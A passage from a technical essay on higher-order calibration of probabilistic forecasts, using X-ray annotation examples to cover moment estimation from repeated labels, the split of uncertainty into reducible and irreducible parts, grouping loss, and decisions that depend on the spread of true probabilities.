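We can remove this excess by estimating moments. The mth moment of a mixture is the average of pᵐ, so the first moment is the mean, and the first two give the variance. For a single case, pᵐ is the probability that m independent readings are all 1. If j of k readings are 1, there are C(k, m) ways to choose m of the k readings, and C(j, m) of those choices contain only 1s. The ratio C(j, m)/C(k, m) is therefore an unbiased estimate of pᵐ, and its average over a group is an unbiased estimate of the group's mth moment.

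For example, suppose three of five doctors call for a cast. The five readings form ten pairs, and both readings are 1 in three of them, so the estimate of p² is 0.30. Squaring the share of 0.6 would give 0.36, but the squared share is too high by p(1 − p)/k on average. If a scan's true probability is 0.6, the squared shares of many five-reading snapshots average 0.408, while the pair estimates average 0.36, the correct value.

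The correction matters less with more readings. Ciosek and colleagues apply the pair formula to a public dataset on weather sentiment in which 20 workers voted on each of 300 items. If 14 of 20 workers give the same answer, the formula gives 0.479, and squaring the share gives 0.49.

The moments are also robust to small errors in a snapshot forecast. Changing one reading in a snapshot changes the estimate of the mth moment by at most m/k. From this, Ahdritz and colleagues deduce that a forecaster with a snapshot error of ε estimates the mth moment to within mε/2, for every m up to k. The 2 appears because a change in a yes-or-no probability counts twice in the L1 distance. If ε is 0.02, the mean is off by at most 0.01, the second moment by at most 0.02 and the third by at most 0.03.

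For pairs, the reverse also holds. Ciosek and colleagues study a forecaster that reports only a mean and a variance. They show that the average error in the first two moments is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average Wasserstein error on pairs. Their definition of second-order calibration therefore agrees with that of Ahdritz and colleagues when the error is zero, and nearly agrees when it is small, if both average over the same groups.

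No method can extract more than k moments from k outcomes per case. The chance that exactly j of the k outcomes are 1 is the average of C(k, j)pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ over the group. When expanded, this expression has no power of p above the kth, so two groups with the same first k moments produce snapshots with the same frequencies.

The two groups of scans described earlier share a mean and a variance. In group A, the true probabilities are split evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. In group B, 84% are 0.5 and the rest are split evenly between 0 and 1. Two readings per scan can't distinguish the groups, since in both, 29% of pairs are 11, 29% are 00 and 42% are mixed. A third reading doesn't distinguish them either, because both groups are symmetric around 0.5 and their third moments also agree. With four readings, the groups differ, as 48.7% of snapshots in group A split three to one, compared with 42% in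 group B.

The distance between the two groups is 0.43. An estimate based on three readings per scan can't depend on which group produced the data, so it must be at least half that distance, about 0.21, from one of them. Tian and colleagues prove a more general result. With t outcomes per case, they find pairs of distributions that agree on the first t moments but lie at least 1/(2t) apart, so no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t), even with unlimited cases. They measure distance by the change in p alone, which makes their figures half as large as those on the L1 scale.

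They also show that a method based on moments reaches an error of order 1/t when there are enough cases. The raw shares have a much larger error, which *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) puts at order 1/√t + 1/√N for N cases, so collecting more cases shrinks only the second term. The slow 1/√k rate in the convergence theorem therefore comes from treating the shares as the true probabilities. The outcomes contain more information than this uses, and we can recover it from the moments or, as in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019), by finding the mixture that makes the observed counts most likely.

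A few moments are enough to limit where the true probabilities can lie. Suppose half the scans in a group have a true probability of 0.65 and half have 0.75. Two readings per scan give the mean, 0.7, and the variance, 0.0025. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 95% of the scans then have a true probability within √(0.0025/0.05), or 0.22, of the mean. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the inequality to higher moments. With four readings per scan, the fourth moment narrows the margin to 0.11, although every scan's true probability is only 0.05 from the mean. These margins assume that we know the moments exactly, and errors in the moments widen them.

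### What counts as a repeated outcome

This assumes that the outcomes in a snapshot belong to the same case, are independent once the case is fixed, and come from the probability we want to forecast. Ahdritz and colleagues name two sources that can meet these conditions. Several people can label the same case, or a small model can learn from a large "teacher" model that answers the same question as many times as we like. Reruns of a simulation can also work if each one starts from the recorded settings and draws new random numbers. If the teacher always returns its most likely answer, or the reruns reuse the same random numbers, every snapshot is unanimous and ambiguous cases look clear.

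Doctors who confer produce a milder version of the same error. Suppose every scan is ambiguous, and the second doctor copies the first on 40% of scans and judges independently on the rest. The doctors now disagree on 30% of scans instead of 50%. The frequency of 11 rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and the formula for the variance gives 0.10 instead of 0. Independent doctors would produce pairs with the same frequencies in a group whose true probabilities had a variance of 0.10, so nobody could detect the copying from the pairs alone.

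Annotators' answers can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Suppose half of all hospitals teach their doctors to put ambiguous fractures in a cast, and the other half teach them not to. Two doctors from the same hospital always agree about an ambiguous scan, so their readings look like scenario 2. Two doctors picked at random from the whole profession disagree half the time, as in scenario 1. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models this kind of dependence in expert predictions by letting similar experts share the same random noise. To avoid the problem, we can draw new annotators at random from the whole population for each case. Johnson and colleagues likewise suggest asking two random experts.

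Dependence that makes readings disagree more often is easier to detect. In any mixture, the average of p² is at least the square of the average p, so independent readings with mean m can disagree on at most a share 2m(1 − m) of scans. If half of all readings are 1 and the doctors disagree on 60% of scans, no mixture fits the data. This could happen if a hospital sent each scan to two doctors with opposite habits.

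Repeated outcomes can also come from a narrower case than the one the forecaster sees. Tian and colleagues use the example of a million people for whom we know whether each had flu in each of the past five years. If one year's infection doesn't affect the next, each person's five outcomes are a snapshot of that person. But if the forecaster sees only age and home town, the true probability is the chance that a random person with the same age and town gets flu, and one person's five years are not independent draws from it. Those outcomes reflect differences between people that nobody could infer from age and town, so the calculated variance overstates how much a better forecaster could learn from age and town alone. A proper snapshot would use a different person with the same age and town for each outcome.

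Finally, the share of experts who predict an outcome can differ from the chance that it happens. In the X-ray example, f*(x) is the share of doctors who would call for a cast. Suppose we instead ask them whether a broken bone will shift without a cast, and they all correctly believe that the chance is 60%. If they must answer yes or no, they all say yes. Every snapshot is then unanimous and the true probability of a yes is 1, but the chance that the bone shifts is still only 60%. Doctors may also split evenly over a fracture that is certain to shift. In both cases, a forecaster calibrated on the doctors' answers gives the right probability of a yes but the wrong probability of a shift. To test forecasts of the shift in the same way, we would need several independent outcomes of the same injury, and each injury has only one.

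## Separating irreducible from reducible uncertainty

A 50% forecast leaves the same total uncertainty in both X-ray scenarios. In scenario 1 every scan is ambiguous, so learning each scan's true probability would remove none of this uncertainty, whereas in scenario 2 every scan is clear, so it would remove all of it. A higher-order forecast splits the total into an irreducible and a reducible part, and if the forecast is higher-order calibrated, the split is correct on average.

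### The split

Let G be the entropy function of a proper loss, such as 4p(1 − p) for the scaled Brier loss. Draw a probability p from a higher-order forecast, and write m for the mean forecast. Then

G(m) = E[G(p)] + (G(m) − E[G(p)]).

The left side is the total uncertainty, which equals the expected loss from stating m if the forecast is right. The first term on the right is the irreducible part, the average loss that would remain if the forecaster learned p before stating a probability. The rest of the total is the reducible part, which is never negative because G is concave. It measures how much learning p would reduce the loss on average, so Peale and colleagues use it to decide when an expert is worth consulting. With Shannon entropy, it is the mutual information between p and the outcome, the average number of bits p reveals about the outcome.

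The table gives the split for three forecasts with a mean of 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier: total | Brier: irreducible | Brier: reducible | 0-1: total | 0-1: irreducible | 0-1: reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The top row is the correct split for scenario 1, and the middle row is correct for scenario 2. But we computed these numbers from the forecasts alone, and any forecast distribution yields a split, whether or not that split is correct. For example, a forecaster who puts half the weight on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1 reports no irreducible uncertainty, even when doctors disagree about every scan.

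### Why calibration makes the split correct

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if a forecaster is higher-order calibrated, the irreducible part of each forecast equals the average of G(f*(x)) over the cases that receive it. The proof takes one line:

E[G(p)] for p drawn from F(x) = E[G(p)] for p drawn from f*([x]) = average of G(f*(x′)) over x′ in [x].

The first equality holds because calibration makes F(x) and f*([x]) the same distribution. The second holds because a draw from the true mixture is the true probability of a case drawn from the level set. The means also agree, so the total uncertainty is correct, and so the reducible part is too. The argument works for every G and needs no assumption about f*.

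First-order calibration guarantees only that the total uncertainty is correct. In the pool where 40% of scans have a true probability of 0.1, 40% have 0.5 and 20% have 0.9, a forecaster who always gives 0.42 has an average Brier loss of 0.974. A higher-order forecaster who gives the whole mixture for every scan has the same mean and total, but also reports that 0.358 of the total is reducible and 0.616 is irreducible, meaning that even a perfect reader of these scans would have that loss.

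The reducible part also equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from their mean, m. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states m, the divergence is L(p, m) − G(p), the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum. For the scaled Brier loss, the divergence is 4(p − m)², so the reducible part is four times the variance of the true probabilities.

The split, like the rest of the guarantee, is an average over a level set. If half the scans in a level set are ambiguous, a quarter are clearly positive and a quarter are clearly negative, the Brier split is 0.5 irreducible and 0.5 reducible. No single scan in that set has an irreducible uncertainty of 0.5.

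The split can still help show where a model needs work. Ahdritz and colleagues ranked photographs by the ratio of the two kinds of uncertainty. Photographs with mostly reducible uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or closely cropped, but people identified them easily. Those with mostly irreducible uncertainty were largely poor or ambiguous pictures that the annotators disagreed about.

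Ahdritz and colleagues discuss another way to measure the reducible part: the average divergence between two probabilities drawn independently from the forecast. The irreducible part stays the same, but for the Brier loss the reducible part doubles, from 1 to 2 in scenario 2. This measure suits a forecaster who states a probability drawn at random from the forecast instead of its mean. In scenario 2, such a forecaster would state 0 or 1 at random and be wrong half the time, with a loss of 4 for each mistake.

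### Two readings are enough for the Brier loss

If a scan has a true probability of p, two doctors reading it independently disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because the first reading can be 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p), is twice that. The irreducible uncertainty for a group of scans is therefore twice the share of scans on which two doctors disagree.

Similarly, if we pick two scans at random from the group and take one reading of each, the readings disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which is half the total. The reducible part is therefore twice the difference between how often readings of different scans disagree and how often readings of the same scan do. In scenario 2, readings of different scans disagree half the time and readings of the same scan never do, so the reducible part is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1.

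This also explains why single probabilities are a poor guide to disagreement among experts. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that disagreement rates computed from such forecasts are biased. The formula 2m(1 − m) gives the disagreement rate between readings of different cases, which is higher than the rate between readings of the same case whenever the true probabilities vary. Mimori and colleagues wanted to predict disagreement because it can show which cases need a second opinion. They tested their method on images from a study of myelodysplastic syndrome, a blood disorder.

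With more than two readings per scan, the estimate averages over all the pairs. If j of k readings are 1, then j(k − j) of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs disagree. If three of five readings call for a cast, for example, 6 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the estimated Brier entropy is 1.2. A scan's true entropy can't exceed 1, but the estimate is unbiased, so errors on single scans tend to cancel out when averaged over a group.

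Treating the share of 1s as the true probability would instead multiply the irreducible part by 1 − 1/k on average.

The disagreement rate also extends to more than two classes. Two independent labels agree with probability Σp², the sum of the squared class probabilities, so they disagree with probability 1 − Σp². This disagreement probability is the usual multiclass Brier entropy, without the extra scaling used here for two outcomes.

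### How many pairs

To estimate the irreducible part for one level set to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, we need the disagreement rate to within 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, the rate among n independently drawn scans differs from its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting t = 0.05 and the bound to 0.05 gives n = 738 pairs.

Ahdritz and colleagues give a much larger number. Their corollary for Brier entropy guarantees an error of at most ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, from

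128(4 ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε²

pairs. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 74,000, a hundred times as many.

Most of the gap exists because their proof learns the whole distribution of pairs to within a Wasserstein distance of ε/8 before computing the entropy from the moments. The required number of pairs grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so eight times the accuracy requires 64 times as many pairs. The remaining factor of about 1.6 arises because the proof bounds the error in the frequency of every possible set of snapshots at once, while we need only the frequency of disagreement.

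The corollary's ε/8 is stricter than necessary even on this route, because it comes from a general theorem that allows for the worst case, in which the errors in different moments add up. A Wasserstein error of 0.05 in the distribution of pairs changes the disagreement rate by at most 0.05, and twice that rate by at most 0.1, so a distance of ε/2 is enough. Someone planning a study of Brier uncertainty can use ε/2 instead.

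The 738 pairs cover only one level set, so a forecaster with a hundred level sets needs 73,800 pairs in total, and more if every estimate must be right at once. Ciosek and colleagues also find that the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the number of groups when they estimate a forecaster's average second-order calibration error. With B fixed groups and n pairs, the error of the natural estimate is of order √(B/n), so four times as many groups require four times as many pairs to keep the same error. Their own method, which adds noise to the forecasts instead of grouping them, has an error of order (log n)^(3/2)/√n for a fixed amount of noise. They prove that no method can do better than order 1/√n in that setting.

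Estimating the reducible part also requires an estimate of the total, 4m(1 − m), whose accuracy depends on the mean m. If the true mean is 0.5 and we estimate 0.52, the total is off by less than 0.002. If the true mean is 0.1 and we estimate 0.12, the total is off by about 0.06.

### Other entropy functions need more readings

Brier entropy is quadratic in the true probability p, so its average depends only on the first two moments of p. Shannon entropy and the 0-1 entropy min(p, 1 − p) are not polynomials, so no fixed number of readings per case determines their averages exactly.

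Groups A and B, which have the same first three moments, show the difference. In group A, half the true probabilities are 0.3 and half are 0.7. In group B, 84% are 0.5, 8% are 0 and 8% are 1. The table gives the irreducible part of the uncertainty for each group.

| Group | Brier | Shannon, in bits | 0-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Three readings per scan cannot distinguish these groups, so any estimate of the irreducible 0-1 loss based on those readings must be off by at least 0.06 for one group or the other. For Shannon entropy, the error must be at least 0.02.

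Ahdritz and colleagues bound the number of readings needed for Shannon entropy by approximating it with a polynomial, which they estimate from the moments. The entropy curve is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so a close approximation needs a high-degree polynomial, and each additional degree requires another reading per case. In their bound, the number of readings per case grows like (1/ε)^1.39, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about 2.6 times as many readings. The polynomial's coefficients can grow exponentially with its degree, and they magnify any error in the moments, so the number of cases in the bound grows exponentially with the number of readings per case.

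This is an upper bound, so a better method might need less. But Brier entropy needs only pairs, and Ahdritz and colleagues recommend it for most practical purposes because the two curves are so similar.

Another option is to collect enough readings that the share of each outcome is close to its true probability. The 0-1 entropy changes by no more than p does, so with a hundred readings per case and a forecast that matches the snapshots perfectly, the general convergence theorem bounds the error in the irreducible 0-1 loss by 0.05.

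### Being right for every entropy function

Suppose a forecaster gives group A's mixture to the scans in group B. Its split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is exactly right under the Brier score, but it reports an irreducible 0-1 loss of 0.30 when the true value is 0.42. So a forecaster can get the split right for one entropy function without being higher-order calibrated.

Getting it right for all of them does. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a forecaster is higher-order calibrated exactly when, on every level set, the irreducible part is correct for every concave function G. One direction is the short proof above. For the other, they use the functions

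G(p) = −e^(tp),

with t between −1 and 1. Each is concave, because the exponential function is convex. If the forecast and the true mixture give the same average for all of these functions, they have the same values of E[e^(tp)] for every t in that range.

As a function of t, E[e^(tp)] is the moment generating function of the distribution. Expanding the exponential shows where the name comes from:

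E[e^(tp)] = 1 + tE[p] + t²E[p²]/2 + t³E[p³]/6 + …

Two such series can agree for every t around zero only if all their coefficients agree, so the two distributions have all the same moments. Distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 that share all their moments are identical, so the forecast equals the true mixture. The functions are unusual measures of uncertainty because they are negative and aren't zero when the outcome is certain. Ahdritz and colleagues note that adding a constant makes them non-negative without affecting the proof.

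But the theorem fails if we allow only symmetric entropy functions, which stay the same when we swap yes and no. Brier, Shannon and 0-1 entropy are all symmetric. For a counterexample, suppose every true probability is 0 or 1 and a forecaster is always certain of the wrong outcome. Since G(0) = G(1) for every symmetric G, the irreducible part of the forecaster's uncertainty is still correct.

That forecaster would fail an ordinary calibration test, but passing one isn't enough to make the theorem true. Suppose two thirds of the scans in a group have a true probability of 0.3 and one third have 0.9, while the forecast puts two thirds of its weight on 0.7 and one third on 0.1. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5 and they are mirror images, so every symmetric entropy function gives the same split for both, even though the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.53.

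The error appears when the loss is asymmetric. If a missed cast has a loss of 4 and an unnecessary one a loss of 1, the entropy function is min(4p, 1 − p). The true irreducible part is then 0.5, but the forecast puts it at 0.33.

### Grouping loss

Research on ordinary forecasts already had a name for the variation that higher-order forecasts describe. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, introduced decompositions of the average loss that include a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. For an ordinary forecast f, let c be the frequency of the outcome among the cases that receive f. With the scaled Brier loss, the average loss is

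E[4(f − y)²] = E[4(f − c)²] + E[4(c − f*)²] + E[4f*(1 − f*)].

The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes the grouping loss as the variation of the true probabilities around their mean within a bin.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the same three-part split for any proper loss and illustrates it with two equally common kinds of case, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to every case has no calibration loss, a grouping loss of 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 and an irreducible loss of 0.36. If the forecast were 0.6, the calibration loss would be 0.04 and the total would rise from 1 to 1.04. Recalibrating the forecast to 0.5 would remove the 0.04 but not change the grouping loss, which the forecaster can reduce only by telling the two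 kinds of case apart.

Grouping loss depends on the true probabilities, whereas reducible uncertainty is computed from the forecast. Ahdritz and colleagues show that the two are equal on every level set when the forecaster is higher-order calibrated. Without higher-order calibration, they can differ greatly. For example, if a forecaster puts half the weight on 0 and half on 1 for scans that are all ambiguous, the reducible uncertainty is 1 and the grouping loss is 0.

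*Beyond calibration* and Mimori and colleagues both use the term epistemic loss for the sum of the calibration and grouping losses, which is the average divergence between the forecast and the true probability. For squared loss, Mimori and colleagues estimate it from repeated labels. They take the squared gap between the forecast and the share of labels in each class, then subtract a correction for chance variation in the labels. Without the correction, even a perfect forecaster would appear to have some epistemic loss. For example, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each case has two labels, the average squared gap between the true probability and the share of 1s is 1/12. The correction divides by the number of labels minus one, so it requires at least two labels per case.

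Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) point out in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* that standard calibration metrics measure only the calibration loss, and they propose new estimators of the grouping loss, which those metrics omit.

The irreducible loss also depends on what the record contains. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado extend the decomposition to a richer description of each case than the forecaster's record provides. Suppose a set of blurred scans all have a true probability of 0.5, and sharper images would give half of them a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The irreducible loss is 1 with only the blurred scans. With the sharper images it would be 0.36, and the other 0.64 would become reducible. The split for the blurred scans therefore measures only the possible gain from reading those scans better, and leaves out any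 gain from a better scanner.

### Ranges for the true probability

The guarantee for ranges read off a forecast also holds for any set of probabilities. If the forecast puts weight 1 − α on a set, widening the set by an L1 distance of δ makes it cover at least 1 − α − ε/δ of the level set. Ahdritz and colleagues call the widened set a higher-order prediction set.

Such a set need not be a single interval. Suppose a forecast puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, with an error of at most 0.01. The two points hold all the weight, so α = 0, whereas a single interval containing both would include every probability from 0 to 1. Widening the two-point set by δ = 0.1 extends it by 0.05 around each point on the probability scale, so the true probability is below 0.05 or above 0.95 for at least 90% of the cases. Doubling the margin raises the guarantee to 95%.

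Ahdritz and colleagues suggest α = δ = √ε as a reasonable choice when ε is fixed, which gives coverage of at least 1 − 2√ε. They also prove that a set widened by δ covers at most the forecast's weight on the set widened by 2δ, plus ε/δ. In the same example, the forecast has no weight between 0.3 and 0.7, so at most 10% of cases can have a true probability between 0.35 and 0.65.

These are sets of probabilities, unlike ordinary prediction sets, which contain outcomes. In both scenarios, a prediction set for a scan with a 50% forecast must include both yes and no to contain the next doctor's reading 90% of the time. The corresponding set of probabilities can be {0.5} in scenario 1 and {0, 1} in scenario 2.

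With only a few readings per case, we can construct an interval directly from the estimated moments m₁, …, mₖ. Set m₀ = 1 and compute the kth central moment, the average of (p − m₁)ᵏ, as

cₖ = Σ C(k, i) · mᵢ · (−m₁)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

The minus sign is missing from the expansion printed by Ahdritz and colleagues, which as it stands gives the average of (p + m₁)ᵏ. Their error bound survives the correction because it uses absolute values. For an even k and a snapshot forecast with error ε, the interval from m₁ − r to m₁ + r contains the true probability for at least 1 − α of the cases if

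r = ((cₖ + kε(1 + m₁)ᵏ/2)/α)^(1/k).

In the group split evenly between true probabilities of 0.65 and 0.75, the first moment is 0.7 and the second is 0.4925, so c₂ = 0.4925 − 0.98 + 0.49 = 0.0025. If the moments are exact, r equals the margin already given for 95% coverage, which is 0.22 with two readings per scan and 0.11 with four.

A small error reverses that advantage. If ε = 0.001, the margin is 0.33 from the second moment and 0.76 from the fourth, and the fourth-moment margin is wide enough to include every probability from 0 to 1. The factor (1 + m₁)ᵏ magnifies the error more as k increases. This factor is smaller when the mean is low, so forecasting the rarer outcome narrows the margins. For the probability of "no cast", which has a mean of 0.3, they fall to 0.29 and 0.58.

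## Which decisions depend on more than the average probability

A hospital deciding today whether to apply a cast can ignore the difference between the two X-ray scenarios. Suppose failing to apply a needed cast has a loss of 4 and applying an unnecessary one has a loss of 1. If p is the true probability that a patient with this scan needs a cast, the expected loss is 1 − p with a cast and 4p without one. Both are linear in p, so their averages over a higher-order forecast depend only on its mean. The mean is 0.5 in both scenarios, which gives an expected loss of 0.5 with a cast and 2 without one, so the hospital should apply the cast. The same is true for any scan with a mean forecast above 0.2, regardless of the forecast's spread.

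### The averaging objection

The same algebra covers every decision whose payoff u(a, y) depends only on the action a and a single outcome y. If p has the distribution F(x) and m is its mean, then

E[ p·u(a, 1) + (1 − p)·u(a, 0) ] = m·u(a, 1) + (1 − m)·u(a, 0).

Two forecasts with the same mean therefore lead to the same action, so a decision-maker seems to have no use for the rest of the distribution.

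Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, made a version of this argument against second-order probabilities. The book, first published in 1954, treats a probability as one person's opinion, which shows in that person's choices. Savage noticed that we feel surer of some of our probabilities than of others, and that we give up the unsure ones when they conflict. He argued against using a second layer of probabilities to express this difference, because if the probability of an event is itself random, we can average it to get what he calls a "composite" probability. That single number would then do the job intended for the second layer, and "nothing would have been accomplished". Savage credits this point to Max Woodbury. He also worried that a second layer would lead to a third, and so on without end, although even an endless hierarchy would average out to one number.

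Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) give this objection in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* as one reason for evaluating only single distributions. They argue that the best action under expected utility depends on a single predictive distribution, and that even models with second-order beliefs usually average those beliefs before anyone acts.

The average probability is also enough for a risk-averse agent. If a patient dreads one result more than its medical harm suggests, u(a, y) can include the dread. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, considers an agent who maximizes the payoff guaranteed with, say, 95% probability. This goal isn't linear in p, but it depends only on the probability of each outcome, which the mean forecast already gives.

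### What first-order calibration guarantees

When a decision depends only on the mean forecast, first-order calibration lets us rely on it. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, list two guarantees it provides: "no surprises", meaning that each action's average payoff is what the forecast implies, and "no regrets", meaning that no rule using only the forecast has a higher average payoff than treating it as the true probability. Both hold because the outcome occurs in a share v of the cases with forecast v. Each action's average payoff over those cases therefore equals its implied payoff, so the action with the highest implied payoff also has the highest actual average.

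Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that probability was at least 0.1. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should apply the same threshold to the forecast, even if it is often far from the true probability.

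Conversely, if a forecaster is not calibrated, some remapping of its forecasts would reduce at least one proper loss. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to scans of which only 70% lead to a call for a cast. If a hospital assigns a loss of 4 to an unnecessary cast and 1 to a missed one, its threshold for applying a cast is 0.8. Acting on the forecast has an average loss of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, while withholding the cast would have an average loss of 0.7. A hospital with the opposite losses has a threshold of 0.2, so the error doesn't affect its decision because 0.9 and 0.7 are both above the threshold.

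The calibration decision loss is the largest improvement that any decision-maker with losses on a bounded scale could get from remapping the forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues explain that no finite sample is enough to estimate it if we allow every remapping. Estimation becomes tractable if we allow only remappings that preserve the order of the forecasts.

### Decision calibration

Full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, because the data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show that a weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough when the decision is known.

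To check it, we group the cases by the action their forecasts recommend. Within each group, the average forecast must equal the frequency of the outcome. The cast decision has two actions, so it needs only two checks.

Suppose half the scans get a forecast of 0.3 and half get 0.7. Both exceed the threshold of 0.2, so the recommendation is a cast for every scan. If 10% of the first half and 90% of the second lead to a call for a cast, the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.5. The forecaster is therefore decision calibrated, although neither forecast is calibrated in the ordinary sense.

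Someone who knows the frequencies can do better than to act on these forecasts. For the scans with a forecast of 0.3, a cast has an average loss of 0.9 and doing nothing has a loss of 0.4. But someone who knows only that the forecaster passed the two checks can't tell that doing nothing is better. Kiyani and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the lowest worst-case loss over all frequencies that the checks allow. They prove that this rule is to act as if the forecasts were true.

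Their proof uses duality, but a shorter argument works. The average loss from applying a cast to every scan depends only on the overall frequency, which the checks fix at 0.5, so the rule has an average loss of 0.5 under all the frequencies that the checks allow. The checks also allow for every forecast being exactly right, and in that case no other rule has a lower loss. So no other rule can have a better worst case.

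The argument extends to any finite number of actions, and one forecaster can serve several decision-makers by passing the checks for each. The argument requires payoffs to be linear in the probabilities, an assumption Kiyani and colleagues state explicitly.

They also tested a case without decision calibration, in which a model predicts demand for shared bikes and a manager must choose a staffing level. On ordinary test data, acting on the forecasts gave an average utility of 0.474, and a more cautious rule gave 0.463. When they changed the outcomes to hurt the first rule as much as the model's known calibration allowed, the first rule gave 0.393 and the cautious rule gave 0.412.

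For a known decision about one outcome, then, a forecaster needs neither the right spread nor a fully calibrated mean.

### Payoffs on several outcomes of one case

Jessica accepts these guarantees in her post. She writes that calibration makes a prediction trustworthy for someone who acts on it alone, but doesn't give a full account of what we know and don't know. She concedes that we never need more than a point estimate if the standard is average loss, so the uses she suggests for second-order uncertainty are indirect, such as communicating beliefs and debugging a model. Some decisions, however, depend directly on second-order uncertainty.

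One such decision is whether to buy a bet that pays 1 if two doctors, reading the same scan independently, both call for a cast. A hospital faces a similar bet if an insurer pays for a cast only when two doctors agree. For a scan with true probability p, the bet wins with probability p². Because p² is not linear in p, the average chance of winning depends on more than the average of p. It is 0.25 in scenario 1 and 0.5 in scenario 2, even though the mean forecast is 0.5 in both. At a price of 0.4, the bet loses 0.15 on average in scenario 1 and gains 0.1 in scenario 2, so it is worth buying only in scenario 2.

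Savage mentions such a case just after his objection. Someone who gives a penny an even chance of landing heads on the first toss may not think it fair, because they might be convinced that it either always lands heads or always lands tails, as in scenario 2. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) also says that we can't tell from someone's betting whether they have a second layer of beliefs, but he limits the claim to bets on a single event.

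We can recover the no-regret guarantee by treating the whole snapshot as one outcome. Let g be a kth-order calibrated forecaster, and suppose the payoff u(a, s) depends on the action and on the share s of 1s among k readings. Within a level set, each share occurs as often as g(x) predicts, so the average payoff of action a is

Σ g(x)(s) · u(a, s), summed over the k + 1 possible shares.

The forecast therefore gives the correct average payoff for every action, so the action it recommends is the best for the level set. If the payoff also depends on the order of the readings, we can replace it with its average over all orders, because independent readings with a given share of 1s are equally likely to arrive in any order. So for any payoff on k outcomes of one case, no rule based on g(x) alone beats acting as if g(x) were true.

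The guarantee holds approximately when the forecast is approximately calibrated. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, changing one of the k readings moves a snapshot by 2/k in L1 distance and changes the payoff by at most 1. A snapshot forecast with a Wasserstein error of at most ε therefore gives an average payoff for any action that is off by at most kε/2. Choosing between two actions can double this error, so the average regret is at most kε, or 0.04 for pairs (k = 2) with an error of 0.02.

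The guarantee covers at most k outcomes. Group A (true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7) and group B (mostly 0.5, with a few clear cases) produce the same distribution of three-reading snapshots, so a forecaster calibrated to third order might give them the same forecast. But a bet that four readings split three to one wins 48.7% of the time in group A and 42% in group B. At a price of 0.45, the bet is worth taking only in group A.

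### Joint predictions

In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) make a more general case for predicting several outcomes together. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate joint forecast yields an average reward at most √(2d) below the best achievable, where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) from the ideal joint forecast to the one used. With d = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1.

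In one example, a service recommends two films out of four and wants the user to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of user. The first type almost always enjoys film 1 and almost never enjoys film 2, and the second type has the opposite taste. Film 3 has a 0.73 probability of appealing to one type and 0.5 to the other, and film 4 has the same probabilities with the types reversed. Averaged over users, films 1 and 2 each have a probability of 0.5, while films 3 and 4 each have about 0.62. A service that picks the two highest averages recommends films 3 and 4 and fails with about 13.5% of users. Recommending films 1 and 2 almost never fails, because each type almost always enjoys one of them.

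A separate higher-order forecast for each film wouldn't solve this problem. Each forecast would put half its weight on a probability of 0 and half on 1. These forecasts wouldn't change if the same users liked both films, and then recommending the pair would fail half the time. The service needs to know how the probabilities of different cases vary together, which higher-order calibration of single cases doesn't cover.

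Joint predictions can also matter when outcomes are predicted one at a time. Wen and colleagues study forecasters that update after each outcome without storing all the earlier data. To predict each new outcome nearly as well as possible, such a forecaster must retain nearly all the information in the past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. In scenario 2, for example, the first reading of a scan determines the second, but a forecaster that has kept only the probability 0.5 lacks the information to work out how much to change it after the first reading.

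*The Neural Testbed* (2021), a follow-up benchmark, suggests that this distinction matters for real models. It compares deep-learning methods on single predictions and on joint predictions of ten outcomes, and finds clear differences between methods on the joint predictions.

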